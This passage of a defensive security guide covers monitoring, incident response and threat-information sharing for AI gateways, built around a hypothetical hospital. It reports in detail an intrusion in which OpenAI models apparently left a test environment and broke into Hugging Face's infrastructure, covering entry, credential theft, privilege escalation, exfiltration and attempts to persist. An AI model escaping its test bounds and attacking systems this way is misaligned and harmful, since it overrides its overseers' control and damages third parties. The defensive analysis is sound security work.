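- It can check prompts in memory for abuse and store only the result. Staff can't review the text later to see whether the check was right, and they can't apply a new rule to old requests.
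- It can store a fingerprint of each prompt, computed with a secret key so that outsiders can't test guesses. Staff can then search for exact copies of a known malicious prompt, but an attacker can avoid a match by changing one word.
- The customer can keep the text on its own systems and the operator the request identifiers. The two can combine their records after an incident, provided the customer has kept its part.

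A customer without a zero-retention contract may agree to have full logs kept for a short period, perhaps 14 days, with encryption and two-person approval for reading them. These logs help only with intrusions found within that period. When staff find one, they need to stop the automatic deletion of relevant records immediately, if the contract allows it.

Checks for hidden model weights regenerate some answers, so they need the prompts, which is a problem when customers have zero-retention terms. For these customers, a laboratory can run each check immediately, delete the text and keep only the score. It should explain this in the contract, since some customers may consider even a brief extra use of their prompts a breach.

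Sending alerts to an outside language model discloses their contents. A local model avoids this but can leave analysts with more work. In three of Canale's simulations, the best local model missed no attacks but left 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4.

### Measuring how well monitoring works

Time to detection is the time between an intruder's first action and the first alert. The team should also measure how long a person takes to read the alert, since an unread alert is of little use. It should report the slowest cases as well as the average, because a few slow cases may do most of the damage. Figures from past incidents leave out intruders who were never found.

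Exercises avoid that problem, because the team knows when each simulated attack began. A tester might make a gateway start a harmless shell, read a fake secret and contact a test address. Some thefts leave very little time to respond, as in Sharma and Sedai's 86-second case. An alert is unlikely to stop a theft that fast, but it can prompt the team to replace the stolen credentials before anyone uses them.

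Outside of exercises, fake keys can help find intruders. The hospital could place an unused provider key in a gateway's settings and raise an alert whenever anyone tries it. No legitimate program needs this key, so false alarms should be very rare.

Coverage has at least two parts: how many systems send usable logs, and how many kinds of attack the rules can detect. If 190 of 200 machines send logs, log coverage is 95 per cent, but that figure is misleading if the missing ten include all the gateways. The team should list important systems separately and check that records arrive complete. In the RAGFlow case, some recorded commands were cut short, which made the final stage harder to reconstruct.

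The team measures coverage by running examples of each type of attack and counting how many raise an alert. The Western Australian standard requires priority detections to be tested at least once a year and after major changes. Some of the examples should be new to the people who wrote the detection rules. In Canale's simulation, tuned rules found 85 per cent of familiar attacks but only 22 per cent of new types.

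Tests can also reveal gaps that are easy to fix. Every method that kept false alarms manageable missed data thefts that showed up only as unusual volume in one log. When Canale compared each account's use of a table with its normal use at that hour, the system caught 29 of 39 such thefts without extra false alarms. The comparison must account for the hour because nightly backups also read a lot of data.

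Attackers also work outside office hours. GreyNoise recorded 1,688 sessions from one campaign in 48 hours over Christmas. A team that works nine to five on weekdays is absent for 128 of the week's 168 hours. If alerts arrive at random times, someone sees them after about 15 hours on average, and an alert that arrives late on Friday afternoon may go unseen for 64 hours.

The hospital can pay for an outside monitoring service or send its most serious alerts to the person already on call for emergency patches. Automatic measures can cover the first few minutes after an alert. Suspending one virtual key or blocking a server's new outbound connections is usually easy to reverse, but shutting down the whole assistant because of a false alarm could leave doctors without it. The hospital should test these arrangements at an inconvenient time, such as 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and record how long it takes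 before someone with the authority to act reads the alert.

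## Responding to an intrusion

Suppose the hospital's on-call engineer gets an alert that the AI gateway has started a command shell and contacted an unknown address. The hospital needs to confirm the intrusion, preserve the evidence, contain the intruder, replace the stolen secrets, rebuild the affected machines, check models and software for changes, restore the service and review what happened. These steps overlap, and staff may have to return to earlier ones if they find another compromised machine. The order still matters, because if staff replace the secrets before containing the intruder, the intruder can steal the new ones too.

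### Confirming the intrusion and preserving evidence

The engineer first looks for an innocent explanation. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for US government agencies, give the example of an administrator using remote tools to install updates. Checking the list of planned changes and phoning the gateway's owner may provide an explanation within ten minutes. If nobody can explain the shell, the hospital should treat it as an intrusion and put one person in charge, who calls the lawyers early because the deadlines for notifying authorities may already be running. Responders should use phones or accounts outside the hospital's own systems, since an intruder with an administrator's login may be reading its email.

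Some of the best evidence exists only in a running gateway's memory, which may contain the intruder's program and a record of its open connections. Restarting the gateway erases both. According to TechTarget, CISA warns that repairing a machine before preserving its data can destroy this evidence and alert the attacker. CISA advises copying the memory and disk of any machine that needs forensic analysis, and keeping a detailed log of the evidence. If the log includes a fingerprint of each copy, the hospital can later show that nobody has altered the copies.

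The orchestration layer can destroy evidence by automatically replacing a failed container and deleting its temporary files, so staff should switch off automatic replacement for the affected program before they touch it. Copying 1 TB of memory from a large machine takes about 17 minutes at 1 GB a second, and the intruder shouldn't remain connected for that long. The engineer can therefore block the machine's network connections first, then copy its memory while it is still switched on. The copy will contain provider keys and patients' details, so it needs the same protection as the originals.

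### Shutting the intruder out or watching longer

Immediately blocking an intruder limits the damage, but the hospital may have found only one of his ways in. CISA (2020) summarised joint advice from agencies in five countries on common mistakes, which include repairing affected systems, blocking the attacker's addresses and resetting passwords too early. These actions can warn an intruder, who may switch to an access route the defenders don't know about. Blocking his addresses can also stop the defenders from seeing what he does.

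In NIST's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to balance quick recovery against the value of observing the attacker. They warn that deliberate delay is dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems. Some teams redirect the attacker to an isolated decoy and observe them there. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting the legal department first, and CISA would limit the technique to advanced security teams, which most hospitals don't have.

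Whether to block an intruder at once or watch first depends mainly on how much damage the intruder can do in the next hour. The thief in Google's million-dollar case was spending about $2,000 a minute, so watching him for an hour would have cost the victim $120,000 and probably revealed little. A hospital should also act at once if someone is copying patient records. But if a spy has been in the network for eight months, another day may do little extra harm, and a spy expelled from one machine will probably return through another. A team that decides to watch should set a time limit, prepare all its blocks in advance and agree on what will end the watch early, such as any attempt to reach the patient records database.

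Delaying a response is riskier when the intruder is an AI agent. On its busiest day, the agent in the Hugging Face intrusion averaged about 320 recorded actions an hour. At that rate, it could have taken nearly 1,300 more actions while a team watched for four hours. The agent also kept moving its control channel, so a team facing such an intruder should cut all outbound connections from the affected machines at the same time.

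For the hospital, this means isolating the gateway before dawn on Sunday. Doctors then work without the assistant, as they have practised.

### Replacing secrets in the right order

The hospital can revoke a stolen provider key immediately, but it should not put the replacement into the old gateway. If the intruder's program is still running there, the program can read the new key as soon as the gateway loads it. In the RAGFlow case, the altered code would have copied each replacement key as the administrator entered it.

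The safer order is to isolate the old gateway, build a clean one and put the new keys only there. The service stays down during the rebuild. A company that cannot accept the downtime can lower the spending limits on the old keys, build the clean gateway, and revoke the old keys when it switches over. This leaves the stolen keys usable for longer, so it's a poor choice if someone is already abusing them.

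Staff should first replace the secrets that can create other secrets. If they replace 40 virtual keys while the intruder still has the gateway's master key, the intruder can issue a new one. They should therefore start with administrators' accounts and open sessions, then deal with the cloud account, the cluster and the secret store. After that they should replace the gateway's master key, then the provider keys and finally the virtual keys. They should do this work from computers that they have good reason to think are clean.

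Temporary credentials can keep working after a password change. At Hugging Face, the agent used the cluster's normal process to request tokens for other service accounts, and each token lasted 24 hours, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026). Staff can usually cancel such a token within the cluster by deleting and recreating its service account. Some cloud providers also let them reject every session that started before a chosen time. If staff can't cancel a credential, they should assume the intruder can use it until it expires.

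### Rebuilding machines and restoring service

Intruders often leave several back doors. CISA warns that if the clean-up is incomplete, they can return to areas the defenders thought were clear. Rebuilding a machine from a trusted copy is therefore safer than searching it for malicious files and deleting them. The copy has to predate the intruder's first action, which may have come days before the first alert. Staff also need to fix the flaw that let the intruder in before they reconnect the machine.

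Nelson and colleagues add that after an intrusion by a highly sophisticated attacker, an organisation may have to replace the hardware. A company that rents its servers can return them and rent others, but if a laboratory owns thousands of accelerators, replacing them would be extremely expensive. The laboratory might first try reinstalling and checking their firmware, and accept some remaining risk.

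Before restarting the assistant, staff should compare its model files with the fingerprints in the separate vault and verify the signatures. They should also check the standing instructions, the retrieval database and the gateway's routing rules. An intruder who changes a route could send doctors' questions through their own server while the answers still look normal. A company that builds software should also look for unauthorised code changes, altered build workflows, and unfamiliar packages or container images, because a malicious package could reinfect a clean machine.

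The hospital can then reconnect a few users and watch for the behaviour that revealed the intrusion. If it reappears, staff isolate the system again and look for what they missed. Nelson and colleagues report that recovery usually used to take a day or two but now often takes weeks or months, so they recommend sharing lessons as soon as someone identifies them. The final review should establish why each step of the attack was possible, and whether the hospital had knowingly accepted that risk in its threat model. Each repair needs a named owner and a deadline.

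### How the intruder got through Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is one of the best documented attacks on AI infrastructure. OpenAI has confirmed that its own models carried out the intrusion after leaving a test environment. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, covers the campaign from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

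According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agent entered through the company's dataset-processing workers by attacking the part that loads datasets. It first used a data file that referred to files on the worker itself. The worker returned their contents, which included its source code and the secrets in its environment variables. The agent then put code in a template in a dataset's settings, and the worker ran it, giving the agent control of a program inside the production cluster.

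From there, the agent obtained the machine's credentials from the cloud metadata service. According to trackr.live, the cluster already trusted those credentials, so it accepted the agent as one of its own machines. The agent also used the permissions of a storage driver, which could create pods anywhere in the cluster. It created a privileged pod with access to its host machine's disk, and no cluster rule prevented this.

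According to Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, the agent then gained full control of the machine, found a credential that worked across many systems when it should have worked on only one, and used a stolen key to join the company's private network. It moved into several internal clusters and reached the systems that manage the company's source code.

The agent sent its results through Hugging Face's own interface and stored some of them in datasets on the site. A destination allowlist that included the company's public service would not have blocked this traffic.

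| Day (UTC) | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up an outside base and control channels |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring the target |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through the cluster and network |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source control |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

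These daily figures come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* and add up to 17,613, the total in Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. They cover about four and a half days, including the time the agent spent preparing its base elsewhere. According to Akamai, the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted about two and a half days.

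### Detection and containment

Hugging Face's alert-sorting system revealed the intrusion by combining several signals. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intruder "earlier this week", which suggests it did so on Monday 13 July, the day of the intruder's last recorded action.

Nearly two thirds of the recorded actions took place on Saturday and Sunday. Expelling the agent at the start of Saturday would have prevented up to 12,699 actions, or 72 per cent of the total, though there may not have been enough evidence by then to recognise the intrusion. But Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend response had been too slow.

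The company removed the agent's access across the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agent it was fighting. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI presentation, reports that after its own investigation OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. The hospital can likewise shut out an intruder before identifying him.

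While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face also retrieved some of the agent's logs from the outside machine the agent had used as its base. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, describes this machine as a publicly accessible coding environment run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The logs made the reconstruction of the attack much more detailed. CISA's 2020 advice warns against touching an attacker's infrastructure because doing so can alert the attacker, but that risk matters less once defenders are already expelling them. A company that wants to collect evidence this way should first get legal advice and contact the machine's owner, who may be another victim.

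### Investigating with language models

Hugging Face's investigators had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and some of the agent's programs were encrypted and split into pieces. The investigators used language models to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials, extract indicators of compromise and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company's own estimate is that this took hours instead of the usual days, which is plausible for such a large and repetitive log.

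The investigators first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and malicious programs, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company.

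Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a capable local model before an incident. The hospital's usual model may be too weak for this work, and the intruder may have compromised the server that runs it. The hospital could keep a verified copy of a stronger model offline and arrange to run it on a separate machine or in a separate cloud account. Staff can test the model on logs from an earlier exercise to see whether it refuses and whether it finds the known attack steps.

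The company stressed that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and said it was giving feedback to the providers. Weakening the safeguards for everyone would also help attackers. Trusted-access programmes such as OpenAI's partly solve the problem by vetting security professionals and relaxing some restrictions for them. A company needs to join before an incident, because it can't wait for approval during one. Even with approval, the hospital would need a local model for logs containing patients' details or working credentials.

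Investigators should also check the model's conclusions against the original logs, because the model can make the same mistakes as one that sorts alerts. A person should review a database's own access records to check a conclusion such as "the intruder did not read this database".

### What the agent reached and how the account changed

Hugging Face found that the agent had accessed the customer content in five datasets, whose names and files suggested they were connected to the test the models were taking. The agent also read operational records about searches on the dataset server. The company found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or hosted applications.

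The company's software supply chain also appeared clean. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that it found no unauthorised code change, container image or package that had gone out to users. It also found no bulk copying from databases, and no changes to them from the machines it examined. Dubach rightly cautions that the agent may have had permission to make changes it didn't make, and that investigators can't see activity that left no trace in the logs they reviewed.

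SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat intelligence team found two public repositories on Hugging Face where the agent had stored its tools, command output and stolen files. The team retrieved 510 of 544 items, uploaded over about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. Other people could have copied them too. Responders therefore need to search public sites for stolen material, save a copy as evidence, and then have the material taken offline.

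On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It said it did not know which model was behind the intrusion and was still checking whether the agent had reached customer data. OpenAI published its own account on 21 July. In its technical timeline of 27 July, Hugging Face listed the affected customer content and corrected its description of the entry. It had first described two ways of running code on the worker, but one of them was actually a way of reading files.

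The count of automated actions also became more precise. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the company's early description of "tens of thousands", while the later timeline included about 17,600 that investigators could recover, so the true number may be higher. The early disclosure was still useful because users could replace their access tokens without waiting eleven days for a full explanation. The company also stated which questions were still open.

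### What Hugging Face repaired

Admission control is a check the orchestration layer makes before starting a new workload. It can refuse a pod configured to access its machine's disk, even if the requester has permission to create pods. Stricter admission controls should therefore block the step that gave the agent full control of a machine. The table matches the company's changes to the steps of the intrusion and lists problems that each change would not solve on its own.

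| Change | Step it repairs | What still needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Closed both flaws in dataset processing | Entry through a malicious dataset | Flaws in other file formats |
| Rebuilt the compromised machines | The agent's continued presence in the clusters | Stolen credentials that still work |
| Revoked affected credentials and began a wider replacement | Movement using stolen credentials | New credentials with permissions that are too broad |
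| Tightened admission controls | Creation of a privileged pod | Unnecessary permission to create ordinary pods |
| Set serious alerts to page a responder within minutes | Slow response at the weekend | Attacks that raise no serious alert |

Faster paging probably offers the widest protection, because it would also help against an intruder who used a different flaw. Removing secrets from the dataset workers would help earlier in the attack, because the agent would have found no credentials in a worker's environment variables.

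### An exercise for a compromised gateway

The hospital can rehearse its response twice a year, using a copy of the gateway with fake keys. Before the exercise, the organiser adds an extra SSH key, a virtual key that nobody approved and a changed route. The exercise begins with the same alert as the one at 3 a.m., and the team works through the following steps:

1. Within 15 minutes, the team confirms the alert, appoints a leader and moves to a separate communication channel.
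2. Within 30 minutes, staff isolate the gateway, start copying its memory and disk, and stop the automatic deletion of logs.
3. Within an hour, they list every credential and service the gateway could reach, starting from the hospital's inventory.
4. They build a clean gateway, replace the credentials in the right order and test that the old ones no longer work.
5. They compare the routes, models and software with approved copies, then restore service to a few test users.

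During the exercise, the organiser announces that the usual approver can't be reached, that a hosted model has refused to analyse the logs and that doctors want the assistant back immediately. The team should check at least these items:

| Credential or service | What to check and do |
|---|---|
| Model providers' keys | Compare the providers' usage figures with the gateway's, then revoke and replace every key |
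| Master key and administrators' accounts | Look for new administrators and raised limits, end all sessions and replace the key |
| Virtual keys | Look for keys nobody requested, then cancel and reissue them all |
| Gateway database | Look for bulk reads and changed settings, and replace its password |
| Routing rules | Compare every destination with the approved list |
| MCP servers and other tools | Check recent actions and replace the credentials they share with the gateway |
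| Secret store | Find every secret the gateway's identity could read, and replace them |
| Cloud account | Look for new roles, machines and AI services, and end existing sessions |
| Cluster | Look for new workloads and service accounts, and cancel the gateway's tokens |
| SSH keys and scheduled jobs | Search other machines for the same additions |
| Staff login service | Replace the secret that connects it to the gateway, and end affected sessions |
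| Web certificate | Revoke it and create a new private key |
| Build system and package store | Check workflows, images and packages, and replace deployment credentials |
| Inference server and retrieval database | Review requests from the gateway, and check model files and documents for changes |
| Logs and backups | Look for gaps, replace the credentials that send data to them and test a backup from before the intrusion |

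The exercise also shows how many people the hospital needs. If the gateway can reach 60 secrets and each takes ten minutes to replace, one person needs ten hours, while four people working in parallel need two and a half. The team fails if it puts a new key into the old gateway or restores service without finding all three of the organiser's changes. If the team finds a credential missing from the inventory, staff add it that day and check other systems for the same omission.

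## Sharing incident information between organisations

After isolating its gateway, the hospital has information that could protect others who run the same software, such as the address that received its stolen keys and the feature the intruder used to get in. The same group may be attacking other hospitals that night. The law requires some reports, but most sharing is voluntary, so the hospital has to decide what to pass on, to whom and how soon, while its staff are still rebuilding machines.

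### What is worth sharing, and for how long

An indicator of compromise is a trace, such as an address or a file fingerprint, that shows a known attacker has been present. Indicators are the easiest things to share, and they usually lose their value first. Suppose an intruder uses each address for five days and a hospital detects him after one day. If other hospitals receive the address within six hours, they can block it for the remaining 3.75 days. If the hospital's lawyers take a week to approve the message, he will already have moved to another address. Other hospitals can still search their logs for the old address and may discover an intrusion they missed.

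Information about attackers' methods stays useful to defenders for months or years. In 2013 the security specialist David Bianco published the "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks types of evidence by how much trouble attackers face when defenders can recognise them. File hashes and IP addresses are near the bottom, and attackers' methods are at the top. For example, if every hospital raises an alert when a gateway starts Python and reads its own keys, an intruder who works that way has to rewrite their tools.

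Details of an unfixed software flaw are the most dangerous information to share. An organisation that finds such a flaw should first tell only the software's maintainers, because a wider warning could also reach attackers. Once a fix exists, everyone who runs the software needs to know within hours, as the LMDeploy attack showed. The information then becomes less valuable as operators install the fix, though some never do.

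Near misses are attacks that failed, for example because a destination allowlist stopped a gateway from sending out its keys. They are easy to share because no customer was harmed, and others can learn from them that an attack is under way and which control stopped it. But a company that has lost nothing has little reason to write a report. Lessons about an organisation's own mistakes stay useful longest. For example, Hugging Face decided to page someone about serious alerts at weekends, which will still be good practice after every address in its timeline has stopped being useful.

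### Turning an intrusion into a report

Suppose the hospital's investigators work out what happened on Sunday 8 November 2026. The intruder exploited a known flaw in the public gateway, started Python, read three model providers' keys and sent them to an outside address. Someone then used one key for about 4,000 requests before the hospital revoked it. The hospital keeps a full internal record and prepares a shorter version for other hospitals.

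| Field | Internal record | Shared version |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Hospital's name and affected sites | "A healthcare provider" |
| Time | 02:47 to 03:31 UTC, minute by minute | 8 November, between 02:00 and 04:00 UTC |
| Software | Product, version, server name and internal address | Product, version and the exposed feature |
| Attacker's traces | Two addresses and one file fingerprint | The same, with the times they were seen |
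| Stolen material | The three keys themselves | "Three model providers' keys, since revoked" |
| Use of the keys | Full request records | "About 4,000 requests, trying 12 models in four minutes" |
| Detection | The alert rule, and a fake key planted to catch intruders | The alert rule |
| Confidence | Investigators' notes | High for the way in, none about who did it |
| Contact | The response leader's name and phone number | A case number at the sharing body |

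The shared version leaves out doctors' prompts and all keys, even revoked ones, because another system may still accept a copy that the hospital forgot. It also leaves out the fake key, because attackers who read the report could learn to avoid it. The hospital should also consider whether several harmless facts identify it when combined. If only one hospital group in a region closed its assistant that Sunday, any local journalist could identify it from the exact minute and the number of sites.

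The addresses the attacker used may belong to other victims, as the Hugging Face case suggests. The report should therefore describe such an address as "used by the attacker" without saying who owns it. The hospital can warn the owner separately.

The hospital then marks the report under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that set how widely recipients may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. TLP:RED restricts a message to the individuals who receive it. TLP:AMBER lets them share it with those who need to know in their own organisation and among its clients, and TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a community, such as hospitals' security staff, but not on a public website. TLP:CLEAR sets no limit on sharing.

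TLP:GREEN suits this report because the flaw already has a fix and the aim is to reach many hospitals quickly. TLP:AMBER, read literally, lets an organisation warn its clients but doesn't mention its suppliers, so a hospital that pays an outside firm to watch its network would have to ask permission before giving that firm the addresses. The labels are a convention and don't encrypt anything or create a contract. A hospital that needs an enforceable promise of secrecy has to get it from the sharing body's membership agreement.

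People can read the table, but a firewall needs the addresses in a fixed format. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is the usual one, and a companion standard, TAXII, moves STIX files between organisations automatically. In STIX, one of the intruder's addresses could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--7c9e6679-7425-40de-944b-e07fc1f90ae7",
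  "created": "2026-11-08T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-11-08T09:00:00.000Z",
  "name": "Address that received stolen gateway keys",
  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.25']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-11-08T02:47:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-11-22T02:47:00Z"
}
```

The last line gives an end date because cloud companies reuse addresses. Without one, recipients might still be blocking this address after an innocent business has rented it. Other STIX objects can link the address to an attack method, or let a second hospital report seeing the same address. The sender also attaches the TLP marking. STIX 2.1 predates the current TLP labels and has no built-in marking for AMBER+STRICT, so both sides should check that their software preserves that label.

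The hospital also labels each step with a technique from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The non-profit research organisation MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, the equivalent catalogue for ordinary computer systems. Shared labels help recipients recognise when differently worded reports describe the same method.

| What the intruder did | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|
| Ran a command through the exposed gateway | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) |
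| Started Python | Command and Scripting Interpreter (AML.T0050) |
| Read the providers' keys from the gateway's settings | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) |
| Sent the keys to an outside address | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) |
| Used a stolen key with a model provider | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) |

ATLAS also lists Cost Harvesting, but the hospital should leave it out, because the thief's motive isn't clear from 4,000 requests. Most of the steps in the table would look much the same on any web server, so it is worth labelling the report with both ATLAS and ATT&CK techniques. Teams that sort their warnings by ATT&CK may not receive a report labelled only with ATLAS.

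### Where to send it

The hospital should first tell the model providers and the gateway's maintainers about the incident. A provider can see where else the thief used the key, and may find the same thief using other customers' keys. After that, the hospital can choose between several channels for sharing the information more widely.

Organisations in the same sector can exchange threat information through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Hospitals have the Health-ISAC, banks the FS-ISAC and technology companies the IT-ISAC. IT-ISAC tells prospective members that its platform handles thousands of indicators each week, which they can load into their own security tools through STIX and TAXII. It also advertises more than 200 playbooks on particular attackers, and runs a monthly group for companies that face AI threats or are installing AI. For the hospital, its own sector's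 centre is probably the best first choice, because the recipients run similar systems and already recognise each other's names.

The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (CISA, 2025) sets out voluntary processes for sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. A report to CISA can reach sectors that the Health-ISAC doesn't serve. But CISA's record with an older service is discouraging. In 2024, its parent department's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through CISA's automated exchange fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor stopped sharing.

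The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier models. A member could use it to warn rivals about an attempt to steal model weights. Few other companies could act on such a warning. A hospital can't join. Members keep their exchanges private, so outsiders can't tell how often they use the agreement or how much detail they share.

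MITRE opened a separate AI Incident Sharing service in October 2024. Organisations submit reports, and MITRE circulates anonymised versions to a group of contributors. MITRE also uses the reports to keep ATLAS up to date with real attacks. The service is therefore useful for sharing attack methods and lessons after the urgent response is over.

Organisations share information about software flaws through separate channels. The CVE system gives each publicly known vulnerability one identifier, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same one. CISA keeps a catalogue of the vulnerabilities for which it has reliable evidence of attacks, and federal civilian agencies must fix these by a deadline. Evidence from a recently attacked company can therefore lead CISA to add a flaw to the catalogue, which many other organisations use to decide what to patch first. The catalogue can lag behind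 attackers, however, as it did with the LMDeploy flaw.

Since July 2026 the US government has also run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI models discover. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that government and industry engineers confirm, prioritise and fix the flaws, and try to avoid duplicate scanning. The White House didn't name the companies involved, but Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that they include developers of open-source models. Gold Eagle publishes its findings through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Gold Eagle could help with a new flaw in the gateway, but it isn't meant for reports of stolen keys.

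A public post-mortem reaches people outside these groups. The accounts from Hugging Face, LiteLLM and PyPI let readers check their own systems and compare different versions of events. Companies publish them late and choose what to include, and attackers can read them too.

| Channel | Members | Main content | Confidentiality | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's playbook and the JCDC | Agencies, companies, foreign partners | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | TLP markings and, while it is in force, the 2015 Act | Little public evidence for AI |
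| Sector ISACs | Companies in one sector | Indicators, methods, advice | Membership rules and TLP | Large volumes, few published results |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Threats to frontier models and from them | Private agreement | Not visible to outsiders |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Contributing organisations | Methods and lessons | Anonymised reports | Little public evidence |
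| CVE and CISA's exploited list | Anyone | Software flaws | Public after disclosure | Widely used for patching |
| Gold Eagle | Agencies, AI developers, critical infrastructure | Flaws found by AI | Limited until disclosure | Too new to judge |
| Post-mortems | Anyone | Full accounts and lessons | Public | Good in a few large cases |

After a gateway intrusion, the hospital could send the indicators to the Health-ISAC and CISA on Sunday morning, the methods by the middle of the week and the lessons once its review is complete. If it waited to send everything in one report, the indicators would lose much of their value because they go out of date soonest.

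### The government's AI-ISAC and the private one

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create and run an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), in partnership with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The AI-ISAC would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive points out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

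Seven months later, the AI information-sharing centre was still being planned. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was going through the government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He knew of no launch date, and the government doesn't appear to have announced one since.

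Meanwhile, other bodies have taken up parts of the work. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, and it launched in July, which shows that the government can act quickly on information sharing when it chooses to. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that CISA was missing from public discussion of a new White House group on AI and cybersecurity. Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. A company that wants to report an AI intrusion to the federal government now has several possible contacts, but the body meant to receive such reports doesn't exist yet.

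A private body already uses the name AI-ISAC. It belongs to the International Association of Certified ISAOs, a group for information-sharing organisations with offices at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. EIN Presswire's press release *New Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) Launches* (2023) announced its inauguration in December 2023, and *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), also from EIN Presswire, announced it again in October 2025, three months after the action plan. People may mistake it for the federal centre because of its address and the former homeland security officials who spoke at its launch event. The 2025 release calls it a "globally trusted platform" but gives no number of members or reports, so a company should ask for both before joining.

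### A new centre or the existing ones

In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the action plan, IT-ISAC argues that the government doesn't need a new centre for AI threats. It says AI is one of many tools attackers use, and nobody has founded an ISAC for phishing or customised malware. An ISAC is supposed to weigh all the threats its members face and tell them which to deal with first, which a centre for one technology can't do. Existing centres already discuss AI threats, pass warnings to one another through a national council and know how their own sectors work. The government could share any intelligence it has about AI threats through them today.

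IT-ISAC has an interest in this conclusion, because a new centre could compete with it for members and government attention. But the hypothetical gateway intrusion supports the conclusion. The hospital's report consists mostly of ordinary addresses and commands, and the Health-ISAC could distribute it without special knowledge of AI.

Researchers at IAPS welcomed the AI-ISAC. One of them, Shaun Ee, argued that better sharing and early attention to security could help AI avoid repeating the history of ordinary software, whose developers put features first for years and left widespread flaws. A more specific reason for a new centre is that model developers see attacks that nobody else can. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites an attack run by AI, with people only supervising, that Anthropic detected through its own monitoring. The targets' sector centres couldn't have warned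 about it at that stage. In a similar case in July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated the same intrusion before either knew the other's part in it.

This is a strong argument for connecting model developers, gateway makers and the companies that use their products, but a weaker one for founding a new organisation, since developers could join IT-ISAC or appoint someone to work with each sector's centre. Andersen seemed to share part of IT-ISAC's concern, as he didn't want to duplicate what private groups already do. But he also wanted to get the centre right so that the industry wouldn't later build a parallel one.

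Morgan Peirce made a different objection in comments on the action plan published by CNAS (2025). She argued that partnerships between government and industry have concentrated on sharing information and neglected planning and training together before an incident. She recommended joint response playbooks and regular exercises with AI scenarios. A hospital that has practised with its model provider knows whom to call if an incident happens overnight, and it can start practising before the dispute over the AI-ISAC is settled.

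### Why companies hold back

The hospital's lawyers will worry that patients could use a shared report in court as evidence of poor security, and that a regulator might read it. They may therefore ask staff to wait until the investigation is complete, by which time most of the addresses will be useless.

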